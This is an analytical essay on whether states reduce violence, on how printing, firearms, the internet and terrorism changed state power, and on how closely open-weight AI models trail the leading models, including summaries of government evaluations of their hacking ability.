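In Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath*, Thomson and Halstead calculate that Pinker's claim about prehistoric hunter-gatherers implies at least 420 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, about four times the figure from skeletons. They warn that their adjustments involve a good deal of guesswork, since many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Only 154 of their skeletons are more than 14,000 years old. Once they allow for modern medicine, they are unsure whether hunter-gatherers were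 more violent than people in the twentieth century.

On these figures, Hobbes was roughly right about farmers without a state and much less right about small bands, which fits Olson's view that such bands can usually keep order by agreement. Thomson and Halstead suggest that the two groups differ because nomads store no food and have no fixed homes, so they can walk away from a fight, while farmers have to stay and defend what they own.

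One objection is that such rates reflect a group's size as well as its violence. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human groups without states, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second, according to *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017). In both species, larger populations lost a smaller percentage of their members. Falk therefore thinks that small groups are more vulnerable but not more violent. A raid that kills ten people kills a tenth of a band of 100 but a negligible share of a nation. In Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*, Pinker answered that Soviet losses exceeded India's because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, not because of the size of the two populations.

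Falk and Hildebolt make a good point about human nature, but it is a weaker objection to the case for states. Someone deciding where to live cares about the chance of a violent death, and that chance was lower in the larger groups. They do raise the possibility that a group's size, rather than its state, protects people. But nobody has found a way to hold millions of people together without some kind of government.

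Skeletons from a single region let researchers follow violence as states rose and fell. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* describes work by Baten and colleagues (2023) on skull injuries in the Fertile Crescent. Injuries were rare among the first farmers, between about 10,000 and 4500 BCE. They rose as settlements became denser and more unequal, fell after 3300 BCE as centralised states appeared, and rose again between 1500 and 400 BCE, when several of those states collapsed. The low starting point fits poorly with Hobbes's view and with the table above, but he would have predicted the later fall and rise. Some skull injuries are accidental, and the collapse coincided with environmental pressures that could have caused fighting by themselves.

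### When policing stops or rises suddenly

Comparisons across centuries make it hard to separate the state's effect from those of wealth, religion and much else. Sudden changes in policing isolate it better. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's police, and the Danes had only an improvised watch until the war ended. The Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose about tenfold, while fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, hardly rose. The game with Anna and Ben would predict this difference, since losing the police reduces the chance of detection most for crimes by strangers. But Denmark also had wartime shortages and uncontrolled weapons, and crime was already increasing before the arrests.

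*Do Police Reduce Crime?*, by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004), examines a cleaner case, in which police were assigned to streets for reasons unrelated to local crime. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. The study compared 876 city blocks over nine months and found about 75 per cent fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks, with little effect even one block away. John Donohue, Daniel Ho and Patrick Leahy later re-examined the data and argued that some thefts may have moved to blocks nearby. The study shows that a visible officer deters crime on one street, but car theft is very different from murder, and the result is weak evidence of how much violence would follow if a whole state stopped working.

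### Weak states and civil war

The best-known study of that larger question is *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. They examined 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and counted 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. These wars killed about 16 million people, roughly five times the battle deaths in wars between states over the same years. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country with 1,000 dollars less income per person had, on average, about 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Once they allowed for income, countries with many ethnic or religious groups were no more likely to have a civil war than others. Mountains, large populations, recent independence and political instability all raised the risk.

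They explained this by the weakness of poor states. A few hundred rebels can survive for years if the government has bad roads, corrupt police and little knowledge of the local population. On this view, grievances are common almost everywhere, but states differ in their ability to find and defeat the people who act on them.

But income measures much more than state capacity. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler attributed the same pattern to wages, since a young man with no job gives up little by joining a rebel army. Edward Miguel and colleagues (2004) found support for an economic effect in 41 African countries, where conflict became more likely after poor rains had cut growth. A dry year lowers incomes long before it weakens a police force, although it may cut tax revenue too. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol (2010) found that the link between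 poverty and civil war disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time, which suggests that older historical differences produced both. Fearon and Laitin's result is therefore compatible with the claim that capable states prevent civil war, but cannot establish it alone.

### Killing by states

A state that has disarmed everyone else can kill on a scale that no gang could manage. In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count the people murdered by governments. He collected high and low published estimates for each regime and settled on a figure in between. His total for 1900 to 1987 was about 169 million, excluding combat deaths. He later raised it to 262 million for the whole century, mainly because he now counted the famine under Mao as murder and had increased his figure for colonial rule. He estimated that governments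 murdered about six times as many people as died in battle.

Many historians think these numbers are too high. A middle figure depends on the estimates on either side of it, and for secretive regimes some of those were guesses by exiles or wartime enemies. Rummel's total for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is far above what researchers have found since the Soviet archives opened. Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked his figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated. There is also reasonable disagreement about famine deaths, which a government may have intended, accepted, or caused by incompetence.

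The answer depends partly on which death toll one uses. The writer Matthew White estimated that all the wars and atrocities of the twentieth century killed 180 million people. Following Pinker, Our World in Data divided this by a hundred years and an average population of 3 billion to get 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The same calculation gives 102 if one uses Rummel's later total and adds his implied 44 million battle deaths. That rate would make the twentieth century, with its powerful states, about as deadly as life before farming, even without counting ordinary murders.

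The comparison with stateless farmers is much more favourable to states. At the farmers' rate of 595 per 100,000 people a year, a world of 3 billion people would have had almost 18 million violent deaths a year, against 3 million on Rummel's figures. This is probably the fairer comparison, since the modern world's population could not live by hunting and gathering, though nobody knows how a modern society without states would behave.

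White also studied history's hundred worst atrocities and concluded, in a line Pinker quotes, that "Chaos is deadlier than tyranny." More of the hundred came from a breakdown of authority than from its use. But this counts atrocities rather than deaths, and a few tyrannies account for an enormous share of the deaths. Breakdown and tyranny are also hard to separate, since many civil wars begin when a government attacks its own people.

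The comparison also depends on the period chosen. Ancient and medieval states kept few reliable totals, and some were very violent. Keeley estimates 250 deaths per 100,000 a year for central Mexico in the century before the Spanish conquest. The figure of 8 for the present century covers only about two decades, and Thomson and Halstead cite forecasts of around a one in ten chance of a war between great powers within thirty years. With an average population of 8 billion, a war would have to kill about 760 million people to raise this century's rate to the one before farming. No past war has killed nearly that many, but states now have enough nuclear weapons to make it conceivable. So the record favours states since about 1945 and, less certainly, over the twentieth century as a whole. For earlier periods, the evidence is too thin for a confident answer.

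### Order without states

Somalia is the usual modern test case for life without a government. The dictator Siad Barre fell in 1991, and the country had no working central state for more than a decade. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures for 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to about 48, infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and extreme poverty became less common. Adult literacy, school enrolment and income per person fell. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and the cattle trade across the Kenyan border grew.

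Leeson's choice of years leaves out the civil war and famine of 1991 and 1992, which killed hundreds of thousands of people during the transition. Vaccines, aid and money from relatives abroad also improved health, and none of these came from the absence of a government. Benjamin Powell and colleagues (2008) answered part of this objection by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and found that it had improved relative to many of them on several measures. But the averages for "stateless" Somalia include Somaliland, a northern region that raises them even though it built its own government and was among the more peaceful areas.

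Leeson claimed only that Somalis did better without a state than under Barre's, which had tortured opponents, bombed its own cities and seized land. That claim is narrower than his paper's title suggests, and fairly convincing. Barre fits Olson's description of a ruler who takes too much.

The anthropologist James C. Scott described people who made the same judgement over many centuries. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) covers the highlands from Vietnam to north-eastern India and southern China, home to about 100 million people. Scott argued that many of these hill peoples descended from people who had fled civilisation to escape slavery, conscription, taxes and the epidemics of crowded valleys. Earlier writers had thought that civilisation had not yet reached them. The hill peoples planted root crops, which stay hidden underground until needed, whereas a tax collector can see rice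 ripen and arrive at harvest time. They moved often, and their loose social structure meant that a conquering king had no chief to bargain with.

The historian Victor Lieberman replied that Scott had relied too much on flight as an explanation. Climate, soil and trade can explain much of how hill people lived, and many groups had never belonged to a valley state. Hill people left few written records, so it is hard to tell whether they chose a crop to avoid taxes or because it grows well on a steep slope. The hills were violent too, as Scott acknowledged, and some highlanders raided their neighbours for slaves to sell in the valleys. Scott limited his argument to the time before about 1950, after which roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills.

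Scott's case still shows a weakness in comparing death rates alone. A peasant might accept a higher risk of being killed in a feud in exchange for freedom from forced labour. Flight also restrained rulers, because a king who had more land than workers lost his army and revenue when his subjects left.

### Redistribution

Rich democracies now redistribute a great deal of income. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. In the years just before the 2020 pandemic, taxes and cash benefits reduced the coefficient from about 0.52 to 0.29 in France, from about 0.51 to 0.40 in the United States, and from about 0.50 to only 0.46 in Chile, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. France and the United States had similar inequality before taxes and benefits, but France reduced it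 by about twice as much.

These figures somewhat exaggerate what the French state does. A retired teacher in France may have almost no income before her public pension, so she appears in the statistics as someone the state rescued from poverty, though without that pension she would have saved more. Among people of working age, the average reduction across the OECD is smaller, a little over a quarter.

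For most of history states did nothing comparable. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that inequality has usually risen in times of stability since the Stone Age. He attributed most large falls to four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions, state collapse and plagues. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest one per cent fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent by 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had destroyed their wealth. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher pay.

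State collapse is the most uncomfortable item on the list because it suggests that ancient states mainly protected the rich. When the Roman Empire fell in the west, its great landowners lost far more than its peasants could. But a collapse that narrows the gap between rich and poor may still leave everyone poorer, and some people hungry.

Scheidel's evidence for early periods is thin, and he often has to infer incomes from house sizes, burials or a few tax lists. He also starts from the largest falls in inequality, so he may give too little weight to smaller ones that add up over time. Several Latin American countries became less unequal in the 2000s without a catastrophe. War also cannot easily explain why inequality stayed low in western Europe for three decades after 1945. The wars helped create high taxes and strong trade unions, but voters kept them in peacetime. So states have redistributed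 on a large scale, though only recently, and it may have taken a disaster for them to start.

### The kind of state the evidence favours

State capacity and restraints on state power seem to prevent different kinds of killing. Fearon and Laitin found that democracy did not reduce the risk of civil war once they accounted for income, so free elections will not protect a country from civil war if its police cannot reach half of its villages. Rummel found that democracies murdered far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships did, and his critics mostly dispute his totals rather than that difference. Democracy gave much less protection to colonial subjects, who had no vote.

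Pinker prefers liberal democracy for this reason, as a Leviathan strong enough to stop citizens killing each other without killing them itself. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, such a state is inside the narrow corridor. Judging by the European homicide record, it may also need less force than Hobbes supposed. England became peaceful with a small army and few officials, while people increasingly took their quarrels to court.

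## What happened to states when earlier technologies spread power?

European rulers built up their monopoly on force while printing and gunpowder were spreading across the continent. Neither technology stopped them, although some governments fell and the fighting lasted for generations.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. By 1500 printers had worked in 205 cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The press cities grew 60 per cent faster over the next century, though they had grown no faster in the century before.

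Printers may have picked cities that were about to boom. To account for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. In the first decades only a few men trained there knew how to cast type, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This method gave a larger but imprecise estimate of the effect. Ports gained most, probably because merchants there could use the new printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Many of those who gained early were therefore traders who had no quarrel with their rulers.

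The Catholic Church also gained early. Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012) describes it as one of the biggest early customers for print, ordering indulgences (which promised relief from punishment for sins) and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. But between 1517 and 1520, Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Rubin also used distance from Mainz to estimate that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, but only 29 points more likely by 1600. He took the decline to mean that print helped start the Reformation, while politics and other factors did more to decide where it lasted. These estimates may be biased because cities near Mainz also lay in the fragmented Holy Roman Empire, where no strong king could suppress heresy, and statistical controls may not remove that difference completely.

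Wars between Catholics and Protestants followed. In the Netherlands and Germany, they held back the cities with printing presses, and Leiden lost a third of its people when Spanish forces besieged it. Dittmar treated these wars as connected to printing, because print had spread the ideas people were fighting over. The Thirty Years War, the last and worst of them in Germany, ended in 1648, almost two hundred years after Gutenberg's press.

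FAI's *AI and Leviathan* series takes its main historical parallel from England, where cheap print let religious dissenters find one another and, the series argues, helped bring on the civil war. The order of events makes this hard to accept as it stands. Charles I lost a war against the Scots and had to summon a parliament in 1640 because he needed money. The crown had long controlled the press through the Stationers, the London company that ran the book trade. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, dates the collapse of that partnership to 1641, two years before the date FAI gives. Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, reports 2,177 titles for 1641, more than in any earlier year, and 4,188 for 1642, when the war began. So the king was already in trouble when he lost control of the press, though the pamphlets may well have hardened both sides. Clegg adds that some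 historians of the book doubt whether the end of licensing had much to do with the increase in titles.

Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, under rules that the poet John Milton thought hardly different from the king's. The rules worked only in part, and an essay published by Gale describes further orders and Acts through the 1640s and 1650s. Meanwhile, king and Parliament were both printing propaganda of their own, according to *Dating Civil War Pamphlets, 1641–1644* (2014). England let licensing lapse for good in 1695, and its governments then relied mostly on prosecuting authors and printers after publication.

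FAI also claims that printing ultimately consolidated the nation state. The most relevant evidence is in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2019), which studies laws that some German cities passed during the Reformation. The laws moved schools, hospitals and poor relief from the Church to city governments, introduced checks on corruption and set up schools to train administrators. Cities with these laws attracted and produced more educated officials, and were at least 25 per cent larger by 1800 than similar cities without them, according to VoxEU's *Origins of growth*. Protestantism alone made no such difference. Popular movements had pushed for the laws, often after plague had weakened the local elite, whereas Protestant princes tended to spend confiscated Church wealth on palaces and offices.

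There is good evidence that presses helped cities to grow and Protestantism to spread, and that some Protestant cities later built better administrations. Nobody has measured the whole chain from presses to stronger states. The claim that printing caused the religious wars is a reasonable interpretation, but it leaves out many other factors, including dynastic ambition and Church land. The claim that AI will lead to disorder and then to stronger states is an analogy with printing.

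### Cannon and rifles

Europeans had cannon by the 1320s, and rebels were among the first to use gunpowder effectively. In the 1420s the Hussites, a religious movement in Bohemia, defeated several crusading armies by firing handguns and small cannon from behind a ring of armoured wagons. But heavy siege guns helped kings more than rebels. They helped the French king retake Normandy from the English in 1449 and 1450, in little more than a year. Noblemen could no longer count on high stone walls to hold out against a royal siege.

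Engineers responded with low, thick, angled walls that could absorb cannon fire. Defenders who could afford these walls regained much of their old advantage. The republic of Siena began building such fortifications in 1553, had too little money left for an army, and surrendered in 1555, according to historian Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988). The new walls also made sieges longer, which required more soldiers. The French army grew from about 50,000 men in the 1550s to almost 400,000 on paper in the 1690s. Some historians think rising tax revenue drove this growth more than the new fortresses did. Either way, small powers found it harder to compete unless they were very rich, like the Dutch Republic.

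The Kalashnikov automatic rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, had nearly the opposite effect. It is cheap, survives mud and neglect, and takes little training to use. *Weaponomics* (Killicoat, 2007) compared assault rifle prices across many countries and found that civil war was more likely where rifles were cheaper, even after controlling for other causes. In Albania in 1997, investment frauds ruined a large part of the population, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. About 2,000 people died. The government regained control within months, with help from an Italian-led force, but many of the rifles reached rebels across the border in Kosovo.

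In *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell (1945) proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. An invented example shows why price matters, and why it also matters how much the king has to guard. Suppose a king has 1,000 to spend on weapons and a rebel lord has 50. If a train of siege guns costs 200, the king can buy five and the lord can't buy any. If the weapon is a rifle that costs 1, the king can arm 1,000 men and the lord 50. The king still has twenty times as many armed men, but if he has to guard 100 villages, he can put only ten in each. The lord can send all 50 of his men to one village and outnumber its guards by five to one.

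The lord probably can't hold the village once the king's other troops arrive. A cheap weapon therefore helps people who can choose where to strike and then disappear more than it helps people who want to govern. It is an open question whether the same is true of cheap drones.

Orwell's rule also leaves out who supplies the weapons. The Soviet Union and China gave rifles to movements they favoured, and the United States armed the other side in several wars. Political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells (2010) found that guerrilla wars made up about two-thirds of civil wars during the Cold War and only about a quarter afterwards. Rebels lost the superpowers' money, training and sanctuary in 1991, though rifles did not become scarce. Much of the apparent shift of power from states to rebels was one state using rebels against another.

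### The internet and the forecasts of 1997

In 1997, when about 2 per cent of the world's people were online, two well-known publications argued that computers would weaken the state. In *Power Shift*, the American foreign-policy scholar Jessica Mathews wrote that power had been concentrating in states since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and that this was over, "at least for a while". She reasoned that cheap communication favours networks, which have no centre, over hierarchies such as governments. She counted citizens' groups, drug cartels and currency traders, who were moving 1.3 trillion dollars a day, among the early winners. When rebels rose in the Mexican state of Chiapas in 1994, activists spread the news online within hours, and she thought the attention sharply limited the government's response.

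Mathews considered security the state's least affected task, noted that only states can impose order and levy taxes, and allowed that nationalism might revive. She still expected the relative power of states to keep falling. Three years later, *In a New World, but Stiffly* (Mathews 2000) repeated that national sovereignty was being eroded. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected in *Foreign Affairs* (1998) that such forecasts assume too much from technology and neglect how people who already hold power can use that power to shape the new connections.

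*The Sovereign Individual*, by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg, argued that gunpowder had produced the nation state by making large-scale violence profitable, and that microprocessors would reverse this. It predicted that rich people would hold encrypted digital money that no tax collector could reach, that governments would have to compete for them as customers, and that welfare states would go bankrupt.

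They were right about much of the technology. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, and billions of people now use it to send messages. Bitcoin appeared in 2009. But most Bitcoin transactions are recorded on a public ledger, which investigators have learned to read. In 2022 the American authorities seized about $3.6 billion worth of bitcoin stolen six years earlier. The FBI also secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom, sold the phones to criminals and read their messages, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2021. Criminals have gained too, because ransomware gangs would find it much harder to collect ransoms without cryptocurrency.

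The forecast about taxation has failed so far. Taxes in the rich countries of the OECD averaged about 33 per cent of national output in 2000 and about 34 per cent in 2023. Companies did use their mobility, and the average tax rate on their profits fell from about 32 per cent to about 24 per cent over the same years. But personal wealth became harder to hide, because more than 100 governments agreed to exchange information on foreigners' bank accounts. Computers had been expected to help people hide money, but they also made it practical to report millions of accounts automatically. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years.

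States also fortified their borders. The world had fewer than twenty border walls and fences when the Cold War ended and more than seventy by the early 2020s. Many governments acted against the citizens' groups that Mathews had seen as rising powers. Kendra Dupuy and colleagues (2016) counted 39 poorer countries that had passed laws restricting foreign funding for such groups.

For a few weeks in 2011, the forecasts looked much more accurate. A street vendor in Tunisia had set himself on fire in December 2010 after officials confiscated his goods, and videos of the protests that followed spread through Facebook and satellite television. President Ben Ali fled within a month, and Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned four weeks later. Mubarak had cut off almost all of Egypt's internet for five days, which may have hurt him. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour (2014) found that protests in Cairo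 spread across more of the city after the shutdown, perhaps because people who could not follow events from home went out to see what was happening.

The internet helped crowds gather faster than rulers expected, but it gave them no army and no party that could govern. In both Tunisia and Egypt, the president fell once the generals stopped protecting him. The Egyptian army took power back in 2013 and killed more than 800 protesters in one day that August. Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, kept the loyalty of enough of his forces to fight a civil war that killed around half a million people, and he lost power only in December 2024. Tunisia was a democracy for a decade, until its president suspended parliament in 2021.

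Governments learned from these events. Egypt passed laws in 2018 that let officials block websites and regulate popular social media accounts as if they were newspapers. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. China had already developed a more selective method. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected millions of Chinese social media posts before the censors could remove them, and found that the censors often left criticism of the government alone but usually removed posts that might bring a crowd together. This makes sense for a ruler whose main danger is that people who already dislike him will act together.

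Mathews's forecast runs to 2047, fifty years after she wrote it. Her caveats have held up better than her main prediction.

### Terrorism after 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in attacks that cost the group perhaps half a million dollars. Anthrax letters killed five more people that autumn, and in December a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. Before the attacks, according to FAI, airport checks were almost invisible and people could drive between Canada and the United States without a passport.

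Forty-five days after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to search and wiretap. In November 2001 it made airport screening a federal job, and a year later it combined 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security. The government began fingerprinting most foreign visitors in 2004, and the number of Border Patrol agents roughly doubled in a decade. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The attacks had changed what voters and officials were willing to accept, though not the balance of force.

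Rare attackers lead to broad surveillance partly because screening for them can flag far more innocent people than attackers. If one passenger in ten million is a terrorist and a screening system wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, it will flag about 100,000 innocent passengers for every terrorist. An agency can reduce that number by collecting more information, but it has to collect it about everyone because it doesn't know in advance who the terrorists are.

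The measures then lasted because a politician who relaxes a check may be blamed for the next attack, while none loses office for keeping people in queues. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the extra American spending would have been worth its cost only if it had prevented more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended bulk collection of those records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it, but in 2024 it renewed a separate power to intercept foreigners' communications, which also captures messages from Americans.

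Defenders of these policies can fairly answer that no attack of similar size has struck the United States since, and that counting foiled plots leaves out people who were deterred from trying. It is hard to know how much of this is due to surveillance rather than to locked cockpit doors or the war on al-Qaeda's leaders. The response also killed far more people than the attacks. FAI cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars that followed had directly killed about 900,000 people, mostly in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Pakistan.

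### How well these cases fit AI

Some governments fell in these cases, but states in general remained more powerful than everyone else. They recovered fastest where the technology passed through a few places they could control. Egypt could cut off the internet by ordering a handful of companies to do it, and every airline passenger has to walk through a gate. No government has been able to control rifles this way, because there are tens of millions of them and they work for decades.

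The time states took to recover varied widely. Religious war in Germany ended almost two centuries after Gutenberg, Arab governments needed a few years to get better at controlling the internet, and Congress acted within weeks of an attack. The American response was quick because the police, courts and intelligence agencies already existed and only needed more money and wider powers, while German cities in the 1520s had to create many of their offices from nothing. But these are a few famous examples, mostly of states that were strong enough to recover, so they can't show how often recovery happens.

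FAI assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as printing, and imagines governments that shrink to a few core tasks. AI has spread faster than printing did, which is one reason to doubt any close parallel. Presses took fifty years to reach 205 cities, while analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release.

AI is also more general than cannon. A king who feared cannon knew that he had to improve his walls. A system that can write, program, keep accounts and help in a laboratory could cause trouble for the police, the tax office and the courts at the same time, and all three would ask for money and skilled staff.

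The comparison may mislead in the other direction too, because states are using AI at the same time as everyone else. This could make the dangerous period short or leave the state further ahead than before. Kings who wanted artillery and large armies needed taxpayers and soldiers, and often had to bargain with both. A government that adapts by using AI may need fewer people and so have less reason to bargain with them.

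## Does AI spread power or concentrate it?

Who gains most from AI depends on whether each side can get a given level of capability, whether it can get the best models, and how much computing power it has. A gang that downloaded the best open-weight model in December 2026 had roughly what the leading companies had been selling a few months earlier. It did not have their newest models, and it could run only as many copies as its hardware allowed. A given level of capability has become cheaper very quickly, but a few companies still have the best models and most of the computing power.

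### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI capability by how long the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. The research institute Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

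This method favours open models. The institute resampled the benchmark results many times to allow for chance, and it counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If it had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, because OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points and were released more than eight months apart.

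In hacking, leading open models trail the most advanced models by four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

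The lag in hacking shrank, while Epoch AI's measure of the general lag grew slightly from its earlier average of three months. Both findings can be right because they cover different skills. But the narrowing in hacking may not have lasted, since AISI was comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models from February or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of six to seven months, using a different set of tests.

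*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent figure for the lag between open and closed models. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. The lag grows daily until someone does, so the figure from release day is the lowest. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

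Much of the spread therefore depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, and they could stop. Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its models, kept Qwen4-Max on its own servers when it launched the model in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

There is also a dispute about whether benchmarks measure the right thing. Epoch's researchers think their four-month estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers may be tuning these models to the public ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, includes private tests in its evaluations. It rated GLM-5.2's general ability level with that of a closed model about six months older, but its hacking ability level with that of one only four months older. In October the benchmarking company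 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that most of it uses private data.

Other critics think the tests are too artificial to settle the matter. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that Epoch and CAISI both test coding in a bare set-up, while programmers use models inside tools such as Claude Code, which the models have trained with. It still estimates from Epoch's index that the gap has been three to seven months since early 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) looks at paid work instead, and judges that recent open models can do many of the coding jobs that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and seven months, which is surprisingly close agreement given how different the methods were.

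### What a lag of a few months means

Suppose the longest task an AI can complete doubles in length every four months, and the leader's best model can now do work that takes a skilled person eight hours.

| Months from now | Leader | Follower four months behind | Follower seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 9.5 hours |
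| 12 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 19 hours |

If capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind always has half of the leader's level, and one seven months behind has about 30 per cent. Neither catches up, but both become eight times as capable within a year. If capability instead doubled every two months, the same four-month lag would leave the follower with only a quarter of the leader's level. The gap in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

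Real measurements of hacking ability come close to this pattern. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed the leaders by about 5.7 months, so they could complete tasks about half as long. These ratios are only a rough guide to power, because completing tasks twice as long does not make an attacker twice as likely to win.

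For some harms, only the follower's own level matters. If a two-hour model can forge convincing invoices and the victim checks invoices by eye, forgers can start as soon as they have one, however far ahead the leader is. A hospital with ten-year-old software is similarly exposed, because its defences do not improve when the frontier does.

In a contest, how capable one side's AI is relative to the other's matters more than its absolute level. If the victim's bank screens invoices with the leader's model, the forgers may get caught more often than they did before either side had AI. The same goes for an army facing rebels or a tax office facing accountants.

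Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the two measures can differ. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. It was far behind in relative terms, but in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, but many small organisations are probably not much better protected.

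AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models. Four months is enough time to patch a browser, but most governments would need longer to replace a payroll system. Defenders also need to prepare before the danger is obvious, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

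### The price of a fixed capability

Prices show the same spread. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28, about 45 times less, for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model that came out five months later. The saving from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 was much smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. Tasks that a model never fails are the easier ones, so the price of harder work may have fallen less. DeepSeek's model also did much worse than Opus 4.5 in the long network attack.

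These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other suppliers. A price can fall because the work costs less to do or because a company accepts a smaller profit to win customers, and in the second case it could rise again. Older estimates vary widely. In 2025 Ben Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Prices are clearly falling, but a single rate would leave out most of the evidence.

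Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing than it used to. On Epoch's index of model capabilities, Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 scores 148 and GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126, yet Kimi K2.5 took only slightly more than a quarter as much computing to train. Developers behind the leaders have some advantages, since they know which methods worked and can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Their progress would probably slow if the leaders stopped building better models or kept their results secret.

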